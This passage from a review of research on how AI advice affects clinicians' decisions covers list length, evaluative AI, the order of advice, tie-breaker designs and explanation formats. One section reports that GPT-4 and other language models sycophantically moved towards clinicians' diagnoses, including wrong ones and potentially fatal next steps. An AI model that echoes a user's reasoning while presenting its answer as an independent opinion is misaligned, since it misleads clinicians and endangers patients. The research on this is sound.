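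Another, simpler possibility is that the physicians moved part of the way towards the advice, as the pathologists in an earlier section did. If a physician would otherwise have chosen a distant plan, and the recommendation pulled her halfway, she would also end up next to the recommended plan. This would improve her decision only because the best plan in these cases was often next to the poor recommendation. That could be luck, since there were only six cases, and a recommendation far from the best plan might have pulled physicians the wrong way. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and they did not record what each physician would have chosen before seeing the advice.

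The physicians' own accounts partly support the researchers' explanation. Those who saw one recommendation were more likely to report that the AI made them second-guess their plan. But only seven physicians wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen one recommendation. One of the seven felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", a feeling that might wear off with daily use.

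Physicians in the other groups were less positive. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. The lists also caused over-reliance. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% unaided. When the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

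*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same research group, examined how advice can influence a doctor's plan even when the doctor doesn't follow it. It treats a decision-support screen as a collection of cues, each of which can affect a different part of a doctor's thinking. The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on complex sepsis cases. The screens combined eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. On one screen, the physician could select any plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would then need a second-line drug.

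In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, physicians used different AI cues to resolve contradictory findings, consider alternatives and settle on a plan. They valued a cue when it concerned a decision that was open to discretion, suited what they were trying to do at that moment, and told them something they did not already know. Some resisted using AI at all. The study did not measure whether the cues improved decisions.

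*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) draws on research with intensive-care clinicians, who found that AI treatment recommendations mostly did not match what they expected from them. It argues that researchers should measure how much a system helps clinicians achieve their own goals, not just how often they follow it correctly. That is reasonable, since counting accepted and rejected recommendations would have missed the adjacent plans in the sepsis trial. But a study that measures only whether clinicians find a system valuable could miss harm they don't notice.

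### How long a list should be

The length of a list of options can act as an implicit recommendation. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, asked 402 US physicians to decide two written cases in which they could keep the existing plan or switch to an alternative. No AI was involved. Physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative, and in 62% when they saw two or more. An older, influential experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir had found the opposite, that adding a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep the existing plan.

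The effect was largest when the existing plan was an opioid for back pain and the alternatives were anti-inflammatory drugs. The share of physicians who chose an anti-inflammatory rose from 30.5% with one on the list to 55.2% with two, then stayed about the same with three (58.8%) or four (55.2%). Random choice would instead have produced a steady rise from 50% to 80%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians group similar options together, and that a larger group may look like the recommended course. They designed the cases so that every option was reasonable, so the trial shows that a list can change choices but not that it improves them.

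Harada's experiment in the previous section showed that a list can also displace a doctor's own ideas, and the section on explanations describes radiologists who made errors because of a ranked list. One proposed improvement is to make the list longer when the system is less certain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. The designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and the method uses past cases to determine how long each list needs to be. A doctor might see one diagnosis for a clear case and five for an ambiguous one.

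The 90% is an average across all cases, and the rate can be lower for some kinds of case. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and the set contains the right answer in 97.5% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones. The overall figure is still 90% (0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60). A doctor who trusted the 90% in the hard cases would be wrong to rule out everything not on the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

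### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more radical change, in which the system gives no recommendation. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Most decision-support systems work like Bluster, but when Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

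Miller proposes "evaluative AI," in which the person chooses which hypotheses to examine, or the system narrows them to a manageable set. The system then shows evidence for and against each one. For the patient with chest pain from the first section, the doctor might select "torn aorta" and see that the sudden onset supports it and a normal chest scan is evidence against it. She could then do the same for a heart attack.

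Miller builds on the previous section's point that experts form a few hypotheses early and then test them, and he adds that good decision-makers look for evidence both for and against each one. A system that opens with an answer interrupts this process and encourages people to fixate on that answer. It also gives them little help if they disagree, because its explanations support its own choice. If the system makes no recommendation, people can't follow one blindly or reject it out of hand. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

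The sepsis trial did not test this proposal. Its lists showed options and their predicted risks but not the evidence for and against each one, and physicians could not ask about a plan of their own.

### Two experiments with lay people

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. They recruited 302 lay people online and asked each to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI's prediction was right for six houses and wrong for the other six.

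The researchers measured evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses have a good location, compared with 20% of other houses, a good location has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, which counts in favour of "high". If 20% of high-priced houses lack a fireplace, compared with 50% of others, the lack of one has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.9, which counts against "high". Adding the weights gives the total evidence for each price if the features are independent.

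One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw only that evidence. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, without a prediction.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for and against each price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
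| Average error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The evaluative format reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a person's stated probabilities and the truth, improved by a small but statistically significant amount. All three groups took around 18 minutes.

However, any cut in over-reliance looks valuable when the AI is wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the evaluative format would lose more right answers than it gained once accuracy passed about 76% (20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6)). The threshold would actually be lower, since some people who reject a wrong prediction choose another wrong answer. Many current systems are right well over 76% of the time on the tasks they were built for. The experiment also had no group working without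 AI, so it can't show whether any format helped.

Even without a stated recommendation, people can work out the AI's prediction by comparing the three displays, because it is the price with the most evidence in its favour. For one house, the evidence favoured "medium" and every participant who saw it chose that price, but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and regard it as an unsolved problem.

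A second experiment in the same year found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 lay people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and working hours. The task differed from the first experiment's, so this was not a strict replication.

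| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No AI | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences between groups are not statistically significant. Participants in the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 for those who had no help or only a recommendation. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time.

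The experiments may conflict partly because they presented the evidence differently. Le and colleagues showed it to everyone, while Kornowicz made participants click buttons to see it, which is closer to Miller's idea that the person should be in control. If people often don't ask for evidence, a design that relies on them to ask will not help much. Kornowicz also planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a gain as small as the one Le and colleagues found. But the evaluative group had the worst average of the five groups, so there is no sign of such a gain in the data.

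Neither experiment tested the people Miller had in mind. Pricing a house from six facts or guessing a stranger's income requires little expertise, and participants had few hypotheses of their own to examine. A doctor can judge whether evidence is relevant and may have information that the system lacks.

### Tests with professionals

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a similar idea with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists. The participants looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with a system that highlighted the areas of the image supporting each of the opposing diagnoses, without giving a verdict. Accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, and experienced users improved significantly on complex cases. Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because they found it harder to weigh two competing explanations. The participants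 judged every image twice, however, so part of the gain could come from a second look. The study also had no group that saw an ordinary recommendation, so it can't show that the opposing explanations worked better than a single answer would have.

Professionals can also find evidence for a wrong answer persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on physicians who saw an LLM's answers with citations. They resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when they thought the citation did not support the answer, but only 35% of the time when they thought it did. These figures come from just 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so they may have rated a citation as supportive because they already agreed with the answer.

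*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information with and without an AI recommendation in emergency care. In the study, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff watched 12 timed video vignettes of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some vignettes, a display gathered the vital signs and examination findings as staff reported them. In others, it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made 75% of its recommendations correct.

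Participants were more likely to decide correctly when AI gave them information and a recommendation than when they had no AI (odds ratio 1.80, interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). Results for the two AI formats did not differ significantly, so the trial does not establish that the recommendation helped.

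The timing of the answers gives another reason to doubt the apparent benefit. The two displays were the same until the recommendation appeared. Yet when participants had already chosen their final answer by then, they were right 64% of the time in vignettes that later showed a recommendation and 55% of the time in those that didn't. Few people changed their answers afterwards. Among 203 decisions in which a participant saw a correct recommendation, only 15 went from wrong to right. Chance or differences between the cases probably account for part of the apparent benefit.

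Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, and some worried that colleagues or lawyers would hold it against them if they departed from the AI's advice. An emergency physician, by contrast, valued a recommendation that differed from their own plan, even a wrong one, because "it forces me to stop and think". Sivaraman and colleagues describe similar reconsideration in the sepsis trial.

In hospitals, a system can also combine a prediction with a way to check it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The developers first tried to explain the model's inner workings, but this did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better, because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment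 of the child. Unlike the approach Miller proposes, the software gives an answer, but it keeps his idea that the person should be able to test that answer. The study covered only nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on further treatment, so it shows what made them willing to trust the software but not whether the software would have improved their decisions.

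## Timing: advice before, with or after the professional's own judgement

A hospital can choose when its staff see a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself. The doctor with the chest-pain patient could read the system's suggestion before she meets him, have it on screen while she examines him, or read it only after writing down her own diagnosis. She and the system could also answer independently, with a colleague looking at the case only if their answers differ.

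| Order of work | Expected effect on anchoring | Expected effect on time | Expected effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI before the case | Strongest pull towards the AI, including on what the doctor asks | Shortest | Least practice at forming a diagnosis |
| AI alongside the case | Strong pull towards the AI | Short | Little practice, unless she reads the case first |
| AI after her own answer | Pull towards her own answer | Longer, because she reopens a finished case | Full practice, and a prompt to reflect when the answers differ |
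| Two independent answers | Neither answer affects the other | A second person's time when they differ | Full practice, but she learns from a disagreement only if someone tells her how it ended |

None of the experiments in this section followed professionals long enough to measure learning, so the last column is based only on argument. Researchers often treat the first two orders as one, because a participant who gets the case and the advice together can read either first.

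### Professionals who commit first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI system gave a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise their findings.

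Radiologists who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's flags reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. The evidence for a finding scored at 58% is almost the same as for one scored at 62%, so comparing findings just below and just above the AI's 60% threshold for flagging tests whether the flag itself had an influence. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who committed first.

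Committing first reduced agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was right, radiologists who committed first were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. When it was wrong, they were correct 66% of the time, compared with 62%. These differences are small enough to be chance. If they are real, committing first would pay only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time, and this one was right on 94% of all findings. (Even that figure flatters the system, because only 7% of the findings were present. Marking every finding absent would have scored 93%.)

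The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of the number on which they and the AI initially disagreed. They were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, which surprised the researchers, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference.

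The five junior specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* also diagnosed before reading the AI's suggestion, but they were more willing to revise and corrected over a third of their wrong answers. This may be partly because their system was built to support its answers with evidence, while the X-ray system showed only a score and a flag.

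In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while diagnosing, so that they could compare the physicians' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Some physicians received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it together with the clinical information, and some received none. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Physicians who made an initial diagnosis before seeing the advice examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

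The physicians in this experiment became more selective, while the veterinary radiologists became less responsive. One possible explanation is that thinking aloud forces people to give reasons, which may make a physician take a disagreement more seriously than she would when working silently through a list of 33 findings.

The best order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, either committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer or seeing the answer alongside the video. Committing first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, because experts who have already given an opinion see a contradiction as a challenge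 to their authority and resist it. Showing the AI's answer alongside the video provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases. If larger studies find the same pattern, committing first would work worst on the cases where doctors most need help.

### Does the first judgement survive?

Making a judgement first can protect people from wrong AI advice only if they stick to a correct judgement after seeing the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with lay people in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first experiment, 150 online participants in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave a rating of low or high, which was wrong for the last defendant.

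Of the participants who judged that defendant before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the wrong rating too, and had to confirm or change their answer. Afterwards only 43.2% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among those who had seen the rating first. A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine defendants, had the same result. The AI was wrong about three defendants, and 31.3% of those who judged first ended up right about all three, compared with 29.5% of the others.

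Most of the participants who went wrong compromised between the AI's rating and the evidence. In the first experiment, 67 of the 150 settled on "medium", while only 25 adopted the AI's rating. Pathologists had similarly moved part of the way towards a number, but on this three-point scale the compromise counted as an error. The statements had been chosen to point clearly to guilt or innocence, so the AI's rating swayed people in cases that should have been fairly easy. The participants had no professional training or reputation to defend, so a judge might hold to a first opinion more firmly, as the veterinary radiologists did.

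### Advice that comes after the questions

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the X-rays, videos, statements or clinical information. A doctor with a real patient has to gather the facts herself, and advice given after she has finished can be based only on what she collected.

This probably explains why late suggestions helped in the trial by Sibbald and colleagues but made no significant difference in Kostopoulou's 2014 trial. Sibbald's participants had seen all the information when the suggestions arrived, whereas Kostopoulou's family doctors had only the facts they had asked for. Software could give a doctor the benefits of both early suggestions and committing first by showing her a broad, unranked list at the start and withholding its ranked diagnosis until she had recorded her own. None of these experiments tested that combination.

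### GPT-4 as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, AI advice before or after they made their own judgement. It used the same six vignettes and marking scheme as the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 had barely improved physicians' diagnoses, but this time GPT-4 had long instructions on how to work with a physician. GPT-4 produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, then a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with agreements marked and a critique of each diagnosis.

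The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote their own answers with the help of Google, UpToDate and similar resources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, and had to decide whether to revise what they had written.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
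| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both groups with AI did significantly better than the conventional baseline, and neither differed significantly from GPT-4 alone. The 3.0-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points but not one this small.

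The AI-first group did score 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a physician would act on. These parts are worth four of the 19 marks, so the gap is about a third of a mark. The two groups did equally well on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. This finding comes from one of several secondary comparisons, and its interval nearly reaches zero, so it needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

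The result fits the idea that advice has more influence when it comes first, which Everett and colleagues also suggest. GPT-4 did better than these physicians on these cases, so more influence would have raised their scores. The trial contained no planted errors, so it can't show how much such errors would have lowered the AI-first group's scores. Even when physicians read the AI's output second, it lowered their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, though scores rose in 52.

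The 75% baseline is the score of the answers that the AI-second group wrote before seeing GPT-4's output, rather than that of a separate control group. The group's 6.8-point gain therefore includes anything the physicians would have gained just by reviewing their answers. They also knew that the AI would follow, and may have put less effort into their first answers. The comparison for the AI-first group is between different people, whom the researchers randomised by session rather than individually. Over half of the AI-first group came from a single hospital, which supplied about a third of the AI-second group. However, the baseline does not look artificially low, since physicians without AI in the 2024 trial had a median score of 74% on the same cases.

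It is less certain that the redesigned system caused the improvement over the 2024 trial. Everett and colleagues point out that GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement. But no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and its physicians had to use the AI on every case. They also had more experience with AI, with only 8% never having used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024.

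Going second took 11.5 minutes per case, compared with 10.5. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

### A second opinion that has read the first

Everett and colleagues had told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before it considered the physician's answers, but after reading the transcripts they suspected that it had not. To check, they sampled 29 cases from each group, covering two of the vignettes, and counted how often all three of a physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list.

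When the physician went first, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the AI-first group, GPT-4 had not been given any physician's answers, so the researchers compared its lists with the answers of physicians in the other group. All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of cases, which shows how much overlap to expect without any influence. For next steps, the figures were 52% when the physician went first and 24% in the AI-first group. The sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 cases to one, is too large to put down to chance.

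Anchoring can therefore affect both the physician, who may move towards an AI answer she reads first, and the AI, whose output may move towards her answer if she enters it first. Everett and colleagues link the AI's shift to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

This matters because agreement between two opinions is reassuring only if the second did not copy the first. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent model gives the same diagnosis in 90% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. If the model agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to 91%. Now suppose the model has read her diagnosis and repeats it in 95% of the cases where she is right and 80% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance to only 73%,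 although she would see the same diagnosis on the screen. In the trial, 97% of physicians in the AI-second group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a later study by some of the same researchers, measured how a clinician's reasoning affected the diagnoses given by 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed 61 difficult published cases three times: alone, after reading an expert's reasoning, and after reading the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning made models include the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of that was copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The flawed reasoning made them include it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied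 widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-4o repeated 78% of the proposed next steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

The researchers then simulated an argument in which the clinician defended a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model was right, and the right diagnosis if the model was wrong. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time and to the right one 100% of the time, so a physician would learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed to the wrong diagnosis about 6% or 7% of the time and to the right one about 27% of the time, so its agreement was more informative but much harder to get.

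Some remedies are easy to apply. In three of the newer models, telling the model that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning restored the accuracy lost when that reasoning was flawed and kept the benefit when it was good. Another remedy is to run the model 20 times on the same case and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5% on average, and kept 73% of the helpful ones. The researchers also recommend that clinicians using a highly agreeable model get its answer before they enter their own.

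That last recommendation seems to conflict with having the physician commit to a diagnosis first, but software could satisfy both. It could send the model only the case while she works, then show her the result once she has recorded her own diagnosis. This would be harder in a hospital than in an experiment, because the patient's record already contains her notes and the tests she chose to order, and a model can infer her hypothesis from them.

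### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

Agudo and colleagues concluded that when a person and an AI disagree, someone else should decide. *Beyond AI advice* tested a version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers simulated this way of working using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. They used the tree to combine the answers that unaided people had given with the AI's answers to the same cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during colonoscopies, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).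 It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who had received explanations along with the advice.

The gain comes from how each method resolves disagreements between the person and the AI. When the AI contradicted them and was right, people who received advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI contradicted the first person and was wrong, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more correct answers than it lost.

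The tree's advantage over advice depends on the AI's accuracy, which varied between datasets (67% for predicting rearrest, for example, and 78% for detecting fake videos). When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice, and when it was wrong, 11.9 points less. If those effects held for other systems, the tree would be more accurate than advice with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time (11.9 / 22.3).

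At the other end of the scale, the AI may be too good to need the tree. If a is the AI's accuracy, p is each person's, and all three answers are independent, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that a correct tie-breaker settles. With p and a both at 80%, the tree's accuracy is 89.6%, compared with 80% for either person or the AI alone. But if p stays at 80%, the AI alone is better once its accuracy passes about 94%. At 95%, for example, it slightly beats the tree's 94.4%. Real errors are not independent, which would reduce the tree's benefit.

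The tree has other drawbacks. It called for a second person in 22% of cases in one dataset and 49% in another, so a clinic with 1,000 scans would need between 220 and 490 extra readings. With a weak tie-breaker, the tree can do worse than ordinary advice. It also did badly against some kinds of advice that came with explanations, on a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The researchers suggest giving the tie-breaking role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. However, the tie-breakers in the data did not know which cases were disputed, and a senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed might judge differently.

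The strongest argument for the tree may be that everyone in it keeps making unaided decisions. The researchers think this would protect against deskilling, the gradual loss of ability that can follow from relying on a machine.

Breast screening in many countries uses two readers per mammogram, though the second may see the first one's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers on scans of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, probably because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers did not correct enough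 of its errors to make up the difference.

### What happens at the moment of disagreement

Most hospitals cannot call in a second doctor whenever a physician and an AI disagree, so the physician has to resolve the disagreement herself. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians who is responsible affects how they resolve these disagreements. They analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians to ten vignettes adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. Every physician diagnosed first, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. The experiment varied only what physicians were told about responsibility.

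| What physicians were told | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (interval 4.3 to 20.7). Equal sharing seemed to lower it, though not quite significantly. Telling physicians at the start that they were fully responsible, which is close to the usual legal position, made no difference. The four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's answer, so the differences arose when they decided whether to revise.

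Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility feel less need to check, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The equal-sharing and reminder groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group, yet they ended 22 points apart. The reminder must therefore have led physicians to change their answers in the right cases, which is a lot to expect from a short on-screen message. With only 24 physicians in each group, the true effect is probably smaller.

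All four groups worked in the same order, yet their scores differed far more than the scores for the two orders in Everett's trial. This suggests that order is only part of the design, and that prompts at the point of disagreement deserve as much testing. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders could lose their effect as physicians get used to them, which could not show up over ten vignettes in one sitting. The next section covers forced delays and other prompts to think.

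## Explanations, confidence signals and prompts to check

A system can show the reasons for its recommendation or its confidence level. Either should help a professional tell good advice from bad. If software suggests a heart attack and points to one raised segment of the heart tracing, the doctor can check that segment and, if it looks normal, reject the suggestion. A confidence level of 55% should make her check more carefully than one of 98%.

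The same displays can also make any recommendation more convincing. Suppose doctors follow a system's right recommendations 75% of the time and its wrong ones 40% of the time. An explanation that raises the first rate to 85% and lowers the second to 25% helps them tell right advice from wrong, while one that raises the rates to 90% and 55% only makes them more likely to agree. The second explanation could still raise average accuracy if the system is usually right, so researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

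Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations might persuade because people tend to avoid the effort of checking each one. Instead, they form a general opinion of the system's competence, and may count the mere presence of an explanation in its favour.

### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats among 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which pairs a few lines about a patient with one or two scans. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

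One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, including its errors. One of these groups saw an answer with little or no explanation, one saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one saw step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Agreed with GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
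|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first entry) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format beat working without AI by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the bare answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

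The list did badly because radiologists usually accepted its first entry even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That could explain the errors in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In the other three cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second, so the ranking probably influenced radiologists too. The early lists that helped family doctors in Kostopoulou's trial were in random order.

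Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the bare answer. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or the bare answer. When GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but gave a faulty explanation, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the bare answer. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, its faults should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis.

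These percentages also come from different cases in each group, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong four times with step-by-step reasoning, so the 30.4% is 28 of 92 decisions. Some of those radiologists might have made the same mistake without AI.

GPT-4 itself got one more case right with step-by-step reasoning than with the bare answer, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. In the first of two checks, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Participants' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list.

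In the second check, they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning then disappeared:

| Group | Accuracy on the restricted set of cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Bare answer | 89.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

The second check is less damaging than it looks. Its percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and scores this high mean GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of them. With so few errors to catch, the check shows that the formats work about equally well when the advice is good, but not whether one of them protects people from bad advice.

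The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that radiologists do better with GPT-4's step-by-step answers than without AI, and that a ranked list can be a risky format. But it is weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps radiologists catch mistakes. A stronger test would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the reasoning, and would include cases where right and wrong diagnoses come with equally fluent arguments.

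### Heatmaps and a biased model

Before language models could write out their reasons, most explanations from medical AI were images, such as heatmaps that colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the system's output. US regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but nobody had established that they did, as Sarah Jabbour, who led the best-known test of this, told The Hospitalist.

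Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, all of them saw an AI system's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and half also saw a heatmap. Some ratings came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased model, which erred in the same way for a particular kind of patient.

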